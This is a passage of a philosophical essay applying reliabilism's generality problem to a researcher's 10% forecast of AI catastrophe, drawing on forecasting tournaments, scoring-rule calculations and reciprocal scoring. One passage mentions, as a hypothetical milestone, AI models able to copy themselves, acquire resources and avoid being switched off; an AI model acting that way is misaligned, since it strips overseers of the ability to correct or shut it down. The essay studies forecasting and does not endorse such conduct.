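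*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, by the evidentialists Conee and Feldman (1998), presents the problem with the case of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain that produce her belief happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process, which can happen again, can be reliable. But these events belong to countless types. Smith is using her eyes, recognising a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People are generally bad at the last of these. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

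Conee and Feldman say that a solution must be a general rule, not a choice of type made case by case, and that it must give plausible verdicts. The rule also must not build an evaluation into its types. If it recognised only two types, belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence, it would amount to evidentialism. They compare a reliabilist who has no rule to someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but decides which type is suitable only after seeing the winner.

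### One forecast, four records

The researcher's forecast belongs with her probability judgments, her judgments about technology, her judgments about unprecedented events decades away and her judgments about AI catastrophe. Suppose she has recorded every probability she ever gave, and we look up the claims she gave about 10%. None of her forecasts about the distant future has come due, so for that type we use old forecasts by people with similar training. Suppose also that each record is a fair guide to how well the process would do in the nearby situations that Dunn counts. The figures are invented.

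| Type of process | Settled claims given about 10% | Number that came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability judgments | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Judgments about technology | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Judgments about unprecedented events decades away | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Judgments about AI catastrophe | 0 | – | – |

If we allow a credence to miss the frequency by up to five percentage points, her forecast is justified when we count all her probability judgments. It is much too low if we count only those about technology, and too high if we count only those about unprecedented events. If we divided the types further, and 60 of the 120 technology claims were about AI and 6 of these came true, her forecast would be justified again.

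All these descriptions of what she did are true, so her defenders and critics can each choose the one that suits them. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, worries about reliabilists who decide by intuition whether a belief is justified, find a process type with a matching degree of reliability, and then cite that type as an explanation, which he calls worthless.

The narrowest type, her judgments about AI catastrophe, has no track record and cannot build up a useful one, although it resembles her forecast most closely. Even if she revised her figure every year until 2100, all her figures would be about the same event. The AI Impacts survey gathered many people's estimates, but a single outcome would settle them all.

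Narrow types also give bad verdicts. Conee and Feldman consider a rule that puts processes in the same type only if they share every causal feature, from the first experience to the final belief. In their example, Jones thinks nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elm leaves look like that, his process is perfectly reliable under the rule, like that of someone who knows what elm leaves look like. Similarly, if the relevant type were "giving 10% to AI catastrophe", a numerologist who arrived at 10% would be as justified as our researcher.

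A broad type of process can produce both reliable and unreliable judgments. A hasty look is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Likewise, the researcher's probability judgments include her forecasts of tomorrow's rain, and her accuracy on those is little evidence of how well she can foresee the end of civilisation.

### What people would call it

We might use ordinary language to decide which process a forecast belongs to. Beddor describes experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to name what they saw in pictures. Shown a Labrador, most people said "dog" rather than "Labrador" or "animal". To test whether people also agree on how to describe the way beliefs are formed, Martin Jönsson showed them clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For twelve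 of the sixteen prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable each character's process was and another rated how justified the belief was, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated.

This may work for detectives, but people already disagree about what to call the researcher's process. Her critics would call it guessing, and her admirers would call it expert judgement. Both terms imply a verdict, so they can't settle the dispute.

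We can't let whoever is assessing a forecaster choose which type of process her forecast belongs to, though Mark Heller's proposal that context determines the type might suggest this. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a very brief glimpse in poor light and thinks her belief unjustified, when in fact she recognised its song. Jones has in mind a type of process that Smith didn't use. A colleague who hears the forecaster say "about 10%" and assumes it is a hunch could be making the same mistake.

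### Typing by ground

On Comesaña's rule, the relevant type for the researcher would be assigning a 10% chance to AI catastrophe on whatever ground she has. He argues that every theory of justification needs an account of what a belief is based on. Beddor illustrates this with Hercule Poirot, who has ample evidence that the groundskeeper murdered the duchess but believes it because of a ouija board. Explaining what is wrong with Poirot's belief requires mentioning the ouija board, so reliabilists may appeal to grounds too.

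Beddor replies that a ground also has many descriptions. Smith's ground might be described as a visual experience, an experience of a tree, or an experience of a leaf with five lobes. If only maples cause that last experience, the rule makes Smith's belief justified even if she knows nothing about lobes and would have said "maple" however many there were. Comesaña could exclude this case by adopting Alston's restriction to features that actually influenced the belief, but several descriptions may still fit. Conee and Feldman point out that when Smith responds to one leaf shape, she also exercises a broader ability to tell trees by their shapes. Similarly, the researcher might be responding to the failure of three particular control techniques, to failures of control in general, or to bad news about AI. The share of cases that end in catastrophe could differ for each.

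Suppose we could solve this, but neither the researcher nor anyone else can identify the ground for her forecast. Comesaña's rule still gives the forecast a type, because it is based on something. But since nobody can tell which type it is, nobody can find out how often catastrophe follows when people have that ground.

Tracing everything that influenced the researcher would not be enough to show what her forecast was based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts an example of Plantinga's in which a man is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief. Similarly, an alarming book could be a cause of the researcher's 10% forecast without being its ground, if the book led her to change jobs and she then picked up the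 number from her new colleagues.

We would also have to decide when the process began. Weatherson argues in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that even before we choose a type, a single belief corresponds to more than one particular process. The researcher's process might have begun fifteen years ago, with her first reading, or a moment ago, when she recalled a figure she had settled on. If much of what she read early on was fabricated, the longer process could be bad and the shorter one good.

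Hatcheries could trust the chick sexer Heimer Carlson before anyone had described his cue, because they could count his mistakes. However we describe his process, it covers many chicks whose sex someone could check. The researcher's forecast has no outcome to check, so we have to count other cases, and we need to know what she based her forecast on to know which ones.

There may therefore be a fact about how reliable her process is that no one can gather evidence on. Reliabilists can accept this. Some facts can't be discovered, such as how many birds were in Rome on the day Caesar died, and reliabilists never claimed that a believer could always discover whether she was justified. But the colleague still doesn't know whether her forecast is justified. And if several descriptions of her ground fit equally well but give different frequencies, there may be no definite fact for him to know.

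### Typing by psychological mechanism

Lyons leaves most of the choice to cognitive psychology, where processes are distinguished by their algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that turn inputs into outputs. Multiplying two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by repeated addition and by the method taught at school are three different processes, even though they give the same answers. Lyons adds parameters, his term for general psychological variables that affect how a process runs, such as attention, mood and the vividness of a memory. He can therefore treat drunken and sober reasoning as different types even if they follow the same steps.

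On this view, a process doesn't usually change with its subject matter. Lyons notes that recognising faces probably involves a different process from recognising other things, but that nobody thinks we recognise ukuleles by one process and candles by another. Her judgments about AI catastrophe may likewise not be a psychological type of their own. If so, we should group her forecast with others that she produces by the same steps, whatever they are about. When her colleague asks, she might retrieve a stored number, judge how easily she can imagine a disaster, or adjust a figure she heard from someone else. Each of these procedures could have a track record on settled questions.

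Psychologists would first have to find out which procedure she used, and it might not be the one she used last year. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* proposes a related rule in which the way a person forms her degree of confidence determines the process type. This rule suits credences well, but a forecaster who has no idea how she formed hers can't apply it to herself.

Even if we knew the procedure, we would not know how reliable it was. Lyons says that an algorithm can be very reliable for one range of inputs and unreliable for another, and that reliability depends on the environment as well as the process. He treats the choice of environment as a separate problem. Judging by how easily examples come to mind might work well for next year's product launches and badly for events without precedent. So we would again have to choose between her record on technology and her record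 on everything, this time as a choice of environment.

### Whether everyone has this problem

Some reliabilists reply that every theory of justification faces the generality problem. Michael Bishop argued this in 2010, and Conee (2013) answers him in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Lyons observes that philosophers have meant different things by the claim. Comesaña means that every theory has to explain what a belief is based on, while Bishop means that every theory has to make sense of people who reason that a belief is probably true because they formed it by a reliable process.

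Internalists could accept an argument our researcher makes from her own track record, but Bishop's point applies to that argument. Her record looks excellent if she cites all her probability judgments and poor if she cites only those about technology. She needs a reason she can find on reflection for preferring one set of judgments to the other.

Internalists don't need to settle which process a forecast belongs to when the forecaster relies directly on her reasons. They can ask whether the failed techniques Carla names support her 10% forecast, without asking how often people like Carla are right. But they do have to say whether her forecast is based on those failures, so they share Comesaña's version of the problem. Showing that both sides share the problem doesn't solve it, and it gives the researcher no better reason to trust her figure.

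### When intuition earns trust

Psychologists have studied when we should expect a person's unexplained judgements to be good. Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for his on the skill of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an intuition should be trusted only if there are stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person has had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

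An environment can meet the first condition and still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where good play reliably improves a player's chances even though he often loses. *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes that draws on their article, contrasts poker with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public information that could help to predict them. So the researcher's uncertainty about what AI systems will do is not enough to disqualify her intuition.

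Her forecast combines several judgements, and some meet these conditions better than others. She has practice at predicting whether a control technique will still work on the next generation of models, and she often learns within months whether she was right. But the models keep changing, so a cue that worked for one generation may fail for the next. She gets patchy feedback on how companies behave under commercial pressure, because she hears about a skipped safety test only if someone reveals it. Governments respond to new technologies slowly and rarely, so she has few cases to learn from.

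Nobody has had any practice at judging whether people could regain control of AI systems much more capable than themselves, or whether a civilisation could recover if they failed. A forecaster also has to combine these judgements into one probability, and she has never found out whether she weights them correctly. Trainee chick sexers, by contrast, had experts to check their answers.

Similar reasoning has led others to doubt forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that there are strong theoretical grounds to expect such forecasts to be poor. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, lists the lack of feedback and the changing nature of the subject among the reasons. Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 predictions and reported that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts'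 *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* attributes that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The comparison is therefore not evidence that experts know no more than non-experts about when AI will arrive, but the theoretical argument does not depend on it.

An intuition that fails Kahneman and Klein's conditions could still be reliable, as Norman's clairvoyance is, but we would have no reason to expect it to be. The researcher might be skilled at the parts of her forecast on which she gets feedback, but we could find out whether that skill carries over to the other parts only by scoring forecasts. We can't rely on her confidence, because Kahneman and Klein found that how sure people feel of a judgement is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. Her feeling that 1% is too low and 50% too high could be just as strong if she had learned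 nothing that bears on the question.

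## What scored forecasts can show about unscored ones

Waiting to see what happens will not help us much to judge the researcher's 10% forecast, because if AI drives humanity extinct, no one will be left to record the outcome.

Human survival so far also does little to score forecasts of extinction. If a thousand civilisations had each built a dangerous technology a century ago, the survivors would look back on a hundred years without an extinction whether 900 of the thousand had since died out or only ten. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past claims because its files include both drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't, but we have no such records of extinct civilisations. Survival is more likely where the risk is low, so it may still count slightly in favour of low estimates, though it is hard to say how much when no one could have observed the alternative.

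If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, billions of survivors could score forecasts of it, but they would have only one outcome to score them against. Suppose the researcher gives such a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 and a sceptical colleague gives it 0.1%. If 2100 arrives without one, she gave 90% to what happened and he gave 99.9%. Someone who had trusted them equally would then favour him by only 53 to 47. If the catastrophe did happen, the same person would favour her by 100 to 1. Survival is strong evidence only against forecasters who were nearly certain of doom, such as Yampolskiy with his 99.99%, and only if they set a date.

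We therefore have to judge the researcher's reliability from forecasts on other questions and hope that skill on those carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record would make us take his forecast of the next by-election more seriously, but not his forecast of the landing. Skill therefore carries over to some extent, and several groups of researchers have tried to find out how far.

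### Skill on questions that settle quickly

Some people are demonstrably good at forecasting political and economic events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. A research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored the competition. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and by 1% among those who had both training and a team to work with. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock were persistently overconfident, but Moore and colleagues point out that those experts lacked practice, incentives and prompt feedback.

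This project produced the first superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's errors, measured by the Brier score, were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. One rival was a prediction market for intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

Tetlock and his co-authors were replying to Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events and who, with several colleagues, had dismissed superforecasting as a masquerade. They conceded that the organisers had deliberately chosen questions on which they thought the chances lay between 10% and 90%, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. The organisers left out questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day. At the time of the reply, nobody had tested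 superforecasters on very unlikely events. Tetlock and his co-authors expected the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events became rarer, though they did not know how quickly. They compared Taleb's complaint to writing off a treatment that improves eyesight by 30% because the patients still can't see predators miles away. That is a fair defence of their methods, but our researcher's claim is about the kind of event for which they expected those methods to help least.

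Her 10% is at the edge of the range the organisers tested, and the superforecasters' own estimate of about 0.4% for extinction by AI is far outside it. If only the size of the number mattered, their record would apply better to her forecast than to their own.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, called for new tournaments that would hold forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy while also addressing threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, answered up to 172 questions. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions whose answers would be known within three years, in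 about ten, and in thirty or more.

The organisers could pay for accuracy only on questions that would be settled soon. For later ones, they paid for persuasive written reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also put participants into teams and asked them to try to persuade one another. Our researcher would have had trouble with this part of the tournament, because she has no reasons to write down.

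The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for AI come from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
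| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so their estimates may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is.

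Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found reasons to doubt that the experts were typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to think about global catastrophe.

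The announcement also prompted discussion of a separate survey of the public, in which people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("one in" some number) produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. The two versions may also have shown different example probabilities, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect would change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

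Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that nobody yet knows how to get people to forecast very unlikely events well, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

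The two groups did differ on AI. Four of the settled questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and whether one would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. AI did better on all four than most participants expected.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
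|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these were four independent tests, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI improved after 2022. A person who misjudged that pace would have been wrong about all four, so the evidence may be closer to a single test that favours the experts by two or three to one.

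The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups expected too much of it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology.

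Two crude rules beat the individual forecasters, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the first rule and none that it beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' accuracy to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts that nothing will change will also be right about catastrophe every year until one happens, so her good record would not be evidence that she knew anything about the risk.

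Other results on AI questions are mixed. In response to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were little better than chance, the forecasting platform Metaculus examined all the AI forecasts on its site and found that its combined predictions clearly beat naive baselines. It says the claim holds only for a small selection of the questions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert on its standing AI panel was substantially underestimating progress, apparently the same mistake forecasters made in the 2022 tournament.

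But forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can repair real software. Some forecasters expected the best score in 2025 to approach 90%, but it ended near 80%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the whole test, so they may explain some of the shortfall, which leaves doubt about who was right even though the question is settled.

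### Does accuracy now predict accuracy later?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-run questions that had been settled, and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So even if skill carried over perfectly from short-run questions to long-run ones, we still could not tell from these results whether to side with the forecasters who are worried about extinction or those who are not.

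Skill may still carry over despite this result. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, and 38 questions are too few to rank them finely, so the comparison might have missed a real connection. It also compared accuracy with opinion, so we need long-run questions whose outcomes are known to find out whether short-run skill goes with long-run skill.

Few studies have waited long enough to score long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues published one in 2023, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades in one subject but not in a neighbouring one. In both subjects, forecasters also had plenty of history to draw on, because countries had acquired nuclear weapons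 and redrawn borders before.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hope to do something similar by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that settle in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even in 2050, the comparison will include only forecasts whose outcomes people have survived to observe.

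In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article about the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may forecast differently when nobody will be able to check their forecasts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues say we would expect this of people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are at less risk of embarrassment. If they are right, a person's short-run and long-run forecasts may come from different processes, and we can learn little about the long-run forecasts from her short-run record.

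The pattern could also arise without bias. A person might expect AI to develop much as everyone else expects until about 2030, and expect disaster only after systems become much more capable than people. Her short-run forecasts would then look ordinary and her long-run forecasts extreme.

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions that would separate the two sides. It brought together 22 people, half of whom thought AI was a serious threat and half of whom thought it wasn't. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They each spent 50 to 100 hours on the topic, looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, and said how each answer would change their estimates. According to Karger, the best single question could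 be expected to close about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25. By the participants' own account, then, almost nothing that could be scored by 2030 would bring the two sides together.

Some answers would have moved the sceptics, though. They would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body concluded by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening, so the question was not expected to close the gap.

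The two sides disagreed less than their headline forecasts suggest. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that both gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI. They disagreed largely about timing, so the mistakes of 2022 matter more than the correlations suggest. A sceptic who thinks the danger is real but distant, and who finds that AI is advancing much faster than she forecast, has a reason to expect the danger sooner, which she can see only because she knows what her low estimate depended on.

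The researcher does not know what her 10% depends on, but she could still say what she would forecast if various things happened, as the participants in the follow-up study did. Her answers would show which scored questions bear on her forecast, at least in her own judgment.

### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters could exaggerate rare risks enormously without it showing in their records. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first forecaster might have earned that record by being slightly better on everyday questions while overstating rare dangers ten-thousandfold.

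Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They say that each must make about a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

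G's floor is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to exceed this noise, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², with the Brier score. Including the constants makes these totals about twenty times as large for the logarithmic score and twice as large for the Brier score.

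The totals are so large because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, F and G forecast different sets of events. G may score better because his events happened to be easier to predict. Nearly all the luck comes from events with middling probabilities, for which F and G would have given the same forecasts.

If F and G answer the same questions, these differences cancel. They get identical scores on 99 questions in 100, and we only have to look at the gap between their scores on the rest. With the logarithmic score, the gap per question has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4 as well. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the mean has to be 1.645 times the standard error, so

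N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

With the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3, the variance is about ε⁴/3, and N is about 81,000. If every question has a true probability below 1%, all of them are useful, and N falls by a further factor of 100.

| Test of F against G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100,000,000 | about 1,000,000,000,000 |
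| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, all probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last two rows treat the total gap as normally distributed. This is a rough approximation, because only four or five of the events in the bottom row would be expected to happen. Correcting for that raises the figures in the bottom row to about 1,400 and 1,000. Scoring a thousand questions would be a large project, but it is possible, unlike scoring a trillion, so this kind of exaggeration can in principle be detected.

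Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If G's floor were 10%, the researcher's figure, about 1,000 shared questions would be enough, or about 100 if all of them had true probabilities below 10%. We can also test a forecaster without comparing her to another. If she gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she is probably exaggerating, because a calibrated forecaster would have less than a 5% chance of that result. If she gives 10%, 29 events are enough.

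Scoring can expose people who underestimate rare risks even faster, because a single event to which they gave no chance ruins their logarithmic score permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, though they acknowledge in a note that under a proper scoring rule the best report is the average of the range. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure should report about 0.5%. That is fifty times her lower figure, but it is her real credence, so the rule gives her no reason to exaggerate.

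Track records can expose a habit of exaggerating small risks. A tournament could find out who has the habit by asking all its participants a thousand questions that settle within a year or two, all about improbable events. It would need far more questions than the 38 that had settled by 2025. Tetlock's first tournaments excluded questions about improbable events. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that it is working on better methods for forecasts of this kind.

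None of this justifies the researcher's 10%, or anyone else's number for AI catastrophe. F knows the true probability of everything, and real forecasters differ from one another in many ways besides a floor. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A thousand AI accidents would not be, because if safety methods worked badly, many of the accidents would happen together. Questions about unrelated events, such as bankruptcies, earthquakes or sports upsets, would avoid this problem, but they would test how the researcher handles small probabilities in general. She may do that well and still know nothing about whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves.

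Questions about AI progress would be more relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to predict more of them well, and such a record would support the part of the researcher's forecast about how fast AI will advance.

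## Evidence of reliability without outcomes

Scored forecasts can help us judge, to some extent, how well the researcher foresees AI progress, but they are little help in judging her forecast of whether people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. For that part of her forecast, we need evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on outcomes. A test can provide such evidence only if a reliable forecaster is more likely to pass it than an unreliable one, and several tests that forecasting researchers have proposed have trouble meeting this condition.

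### Predicting other forecasters

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that would not be settled for many years. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Organisers recruit people with good track records, split them into teams that work independently, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer her prediction, the more she wins, and she can learn her score the same day.

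John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. A clever player ignores her own taste, but Karger and his co-authors argue that forecasters will still report what they believe. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same figure. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. If the prize is worth the effort, they will all say 500 million.

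The argument depends heavily on the expectation that people who work seriously on a question will reach the same answer. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament were still far apart on AI after four months of work and argument, so a participant who had studied the subject had little reason to expect the others to reach her figure.

Karger and his co-authors also offer a mathematical model. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. If T is her best estimate of the truth and M is the average forecast she expects from the others, her best report is

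report = (αT + πM) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is independent and equally likely to err in either direction. What she expects the others to say (M) then equals her own estimate (T), and she reports T. If she thinks the others share an error, M and T differ. Suppose the researcher is right that the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best report is (10 + 3 × 1) / 4, or 3.25%. If she shared their error, she would report 1% and get an excellent score.

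Karger and his co-authors reply that people with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. This is plausible for elections and economic output, on which superforecasters have proved well calibrated, but nobody has a record on extinction. They also consider a forecaster who would lose money by using information that the other team lacks, and they propose large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for an obscure article, but not for a sense of AI systems that took the researcher fifteen years to acquire. If that sense is what makes her reliable, reciprocal scoring gives her an incentive to ignore it.

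Karger and his co-authors tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered one group prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes and another prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, a control group, they drew the winners by lot. Seventeen superforecasters also took part, with prizes for matching the outcomes.

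The errors in the table are scaled so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower numbers are better. People gave a middle estimate for each quantity and four other points to show how uncertain they were.

| Group | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, all five points |
|---|---|---|
| Control (winners drawn by lot) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
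| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, people who aimed at the superforecasters did as well as people who aimed at the truth. They did slightly worse when all five points counted, but better than the control group on both measures. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the superforecasters in this case were close to the truth, so aiming at them meant aiming near it. The participants could also look up the latest figures for everything they had to forecast. We don't know whether the panel is close to the truth about AI catastrophe, which is what we wanted the method to help us find out.

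In a further study, Karger and his co-authors asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how various government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations stand up well in hindsight. Agreement between two teams that read the same news is weaker evidence of reliability than how well their recommendations held up. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which Karger wrote with Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, says that teams may converge because they share misconceptions. It calls scores for predicting other people's estimates a silver standard and recommends trusting them only where they can be shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict facts.

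### Why the best predictors were less worried

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For AI, it compared the top fifth of predictors in each group with the whole group.

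| Median forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | Best predictors among them | All AI experts | Best predictors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting others goes with accuracy about the distant future, these figures are evidence against the researcher's 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute says there is evidence that this skill goes with accuracy over short periods, but not enough to tell whether the same holds over long ones. The group of best predictors among the AI experts also had only five members. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting one another, but they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. The institute suggests that superforecasters may predict one another well because they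 are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

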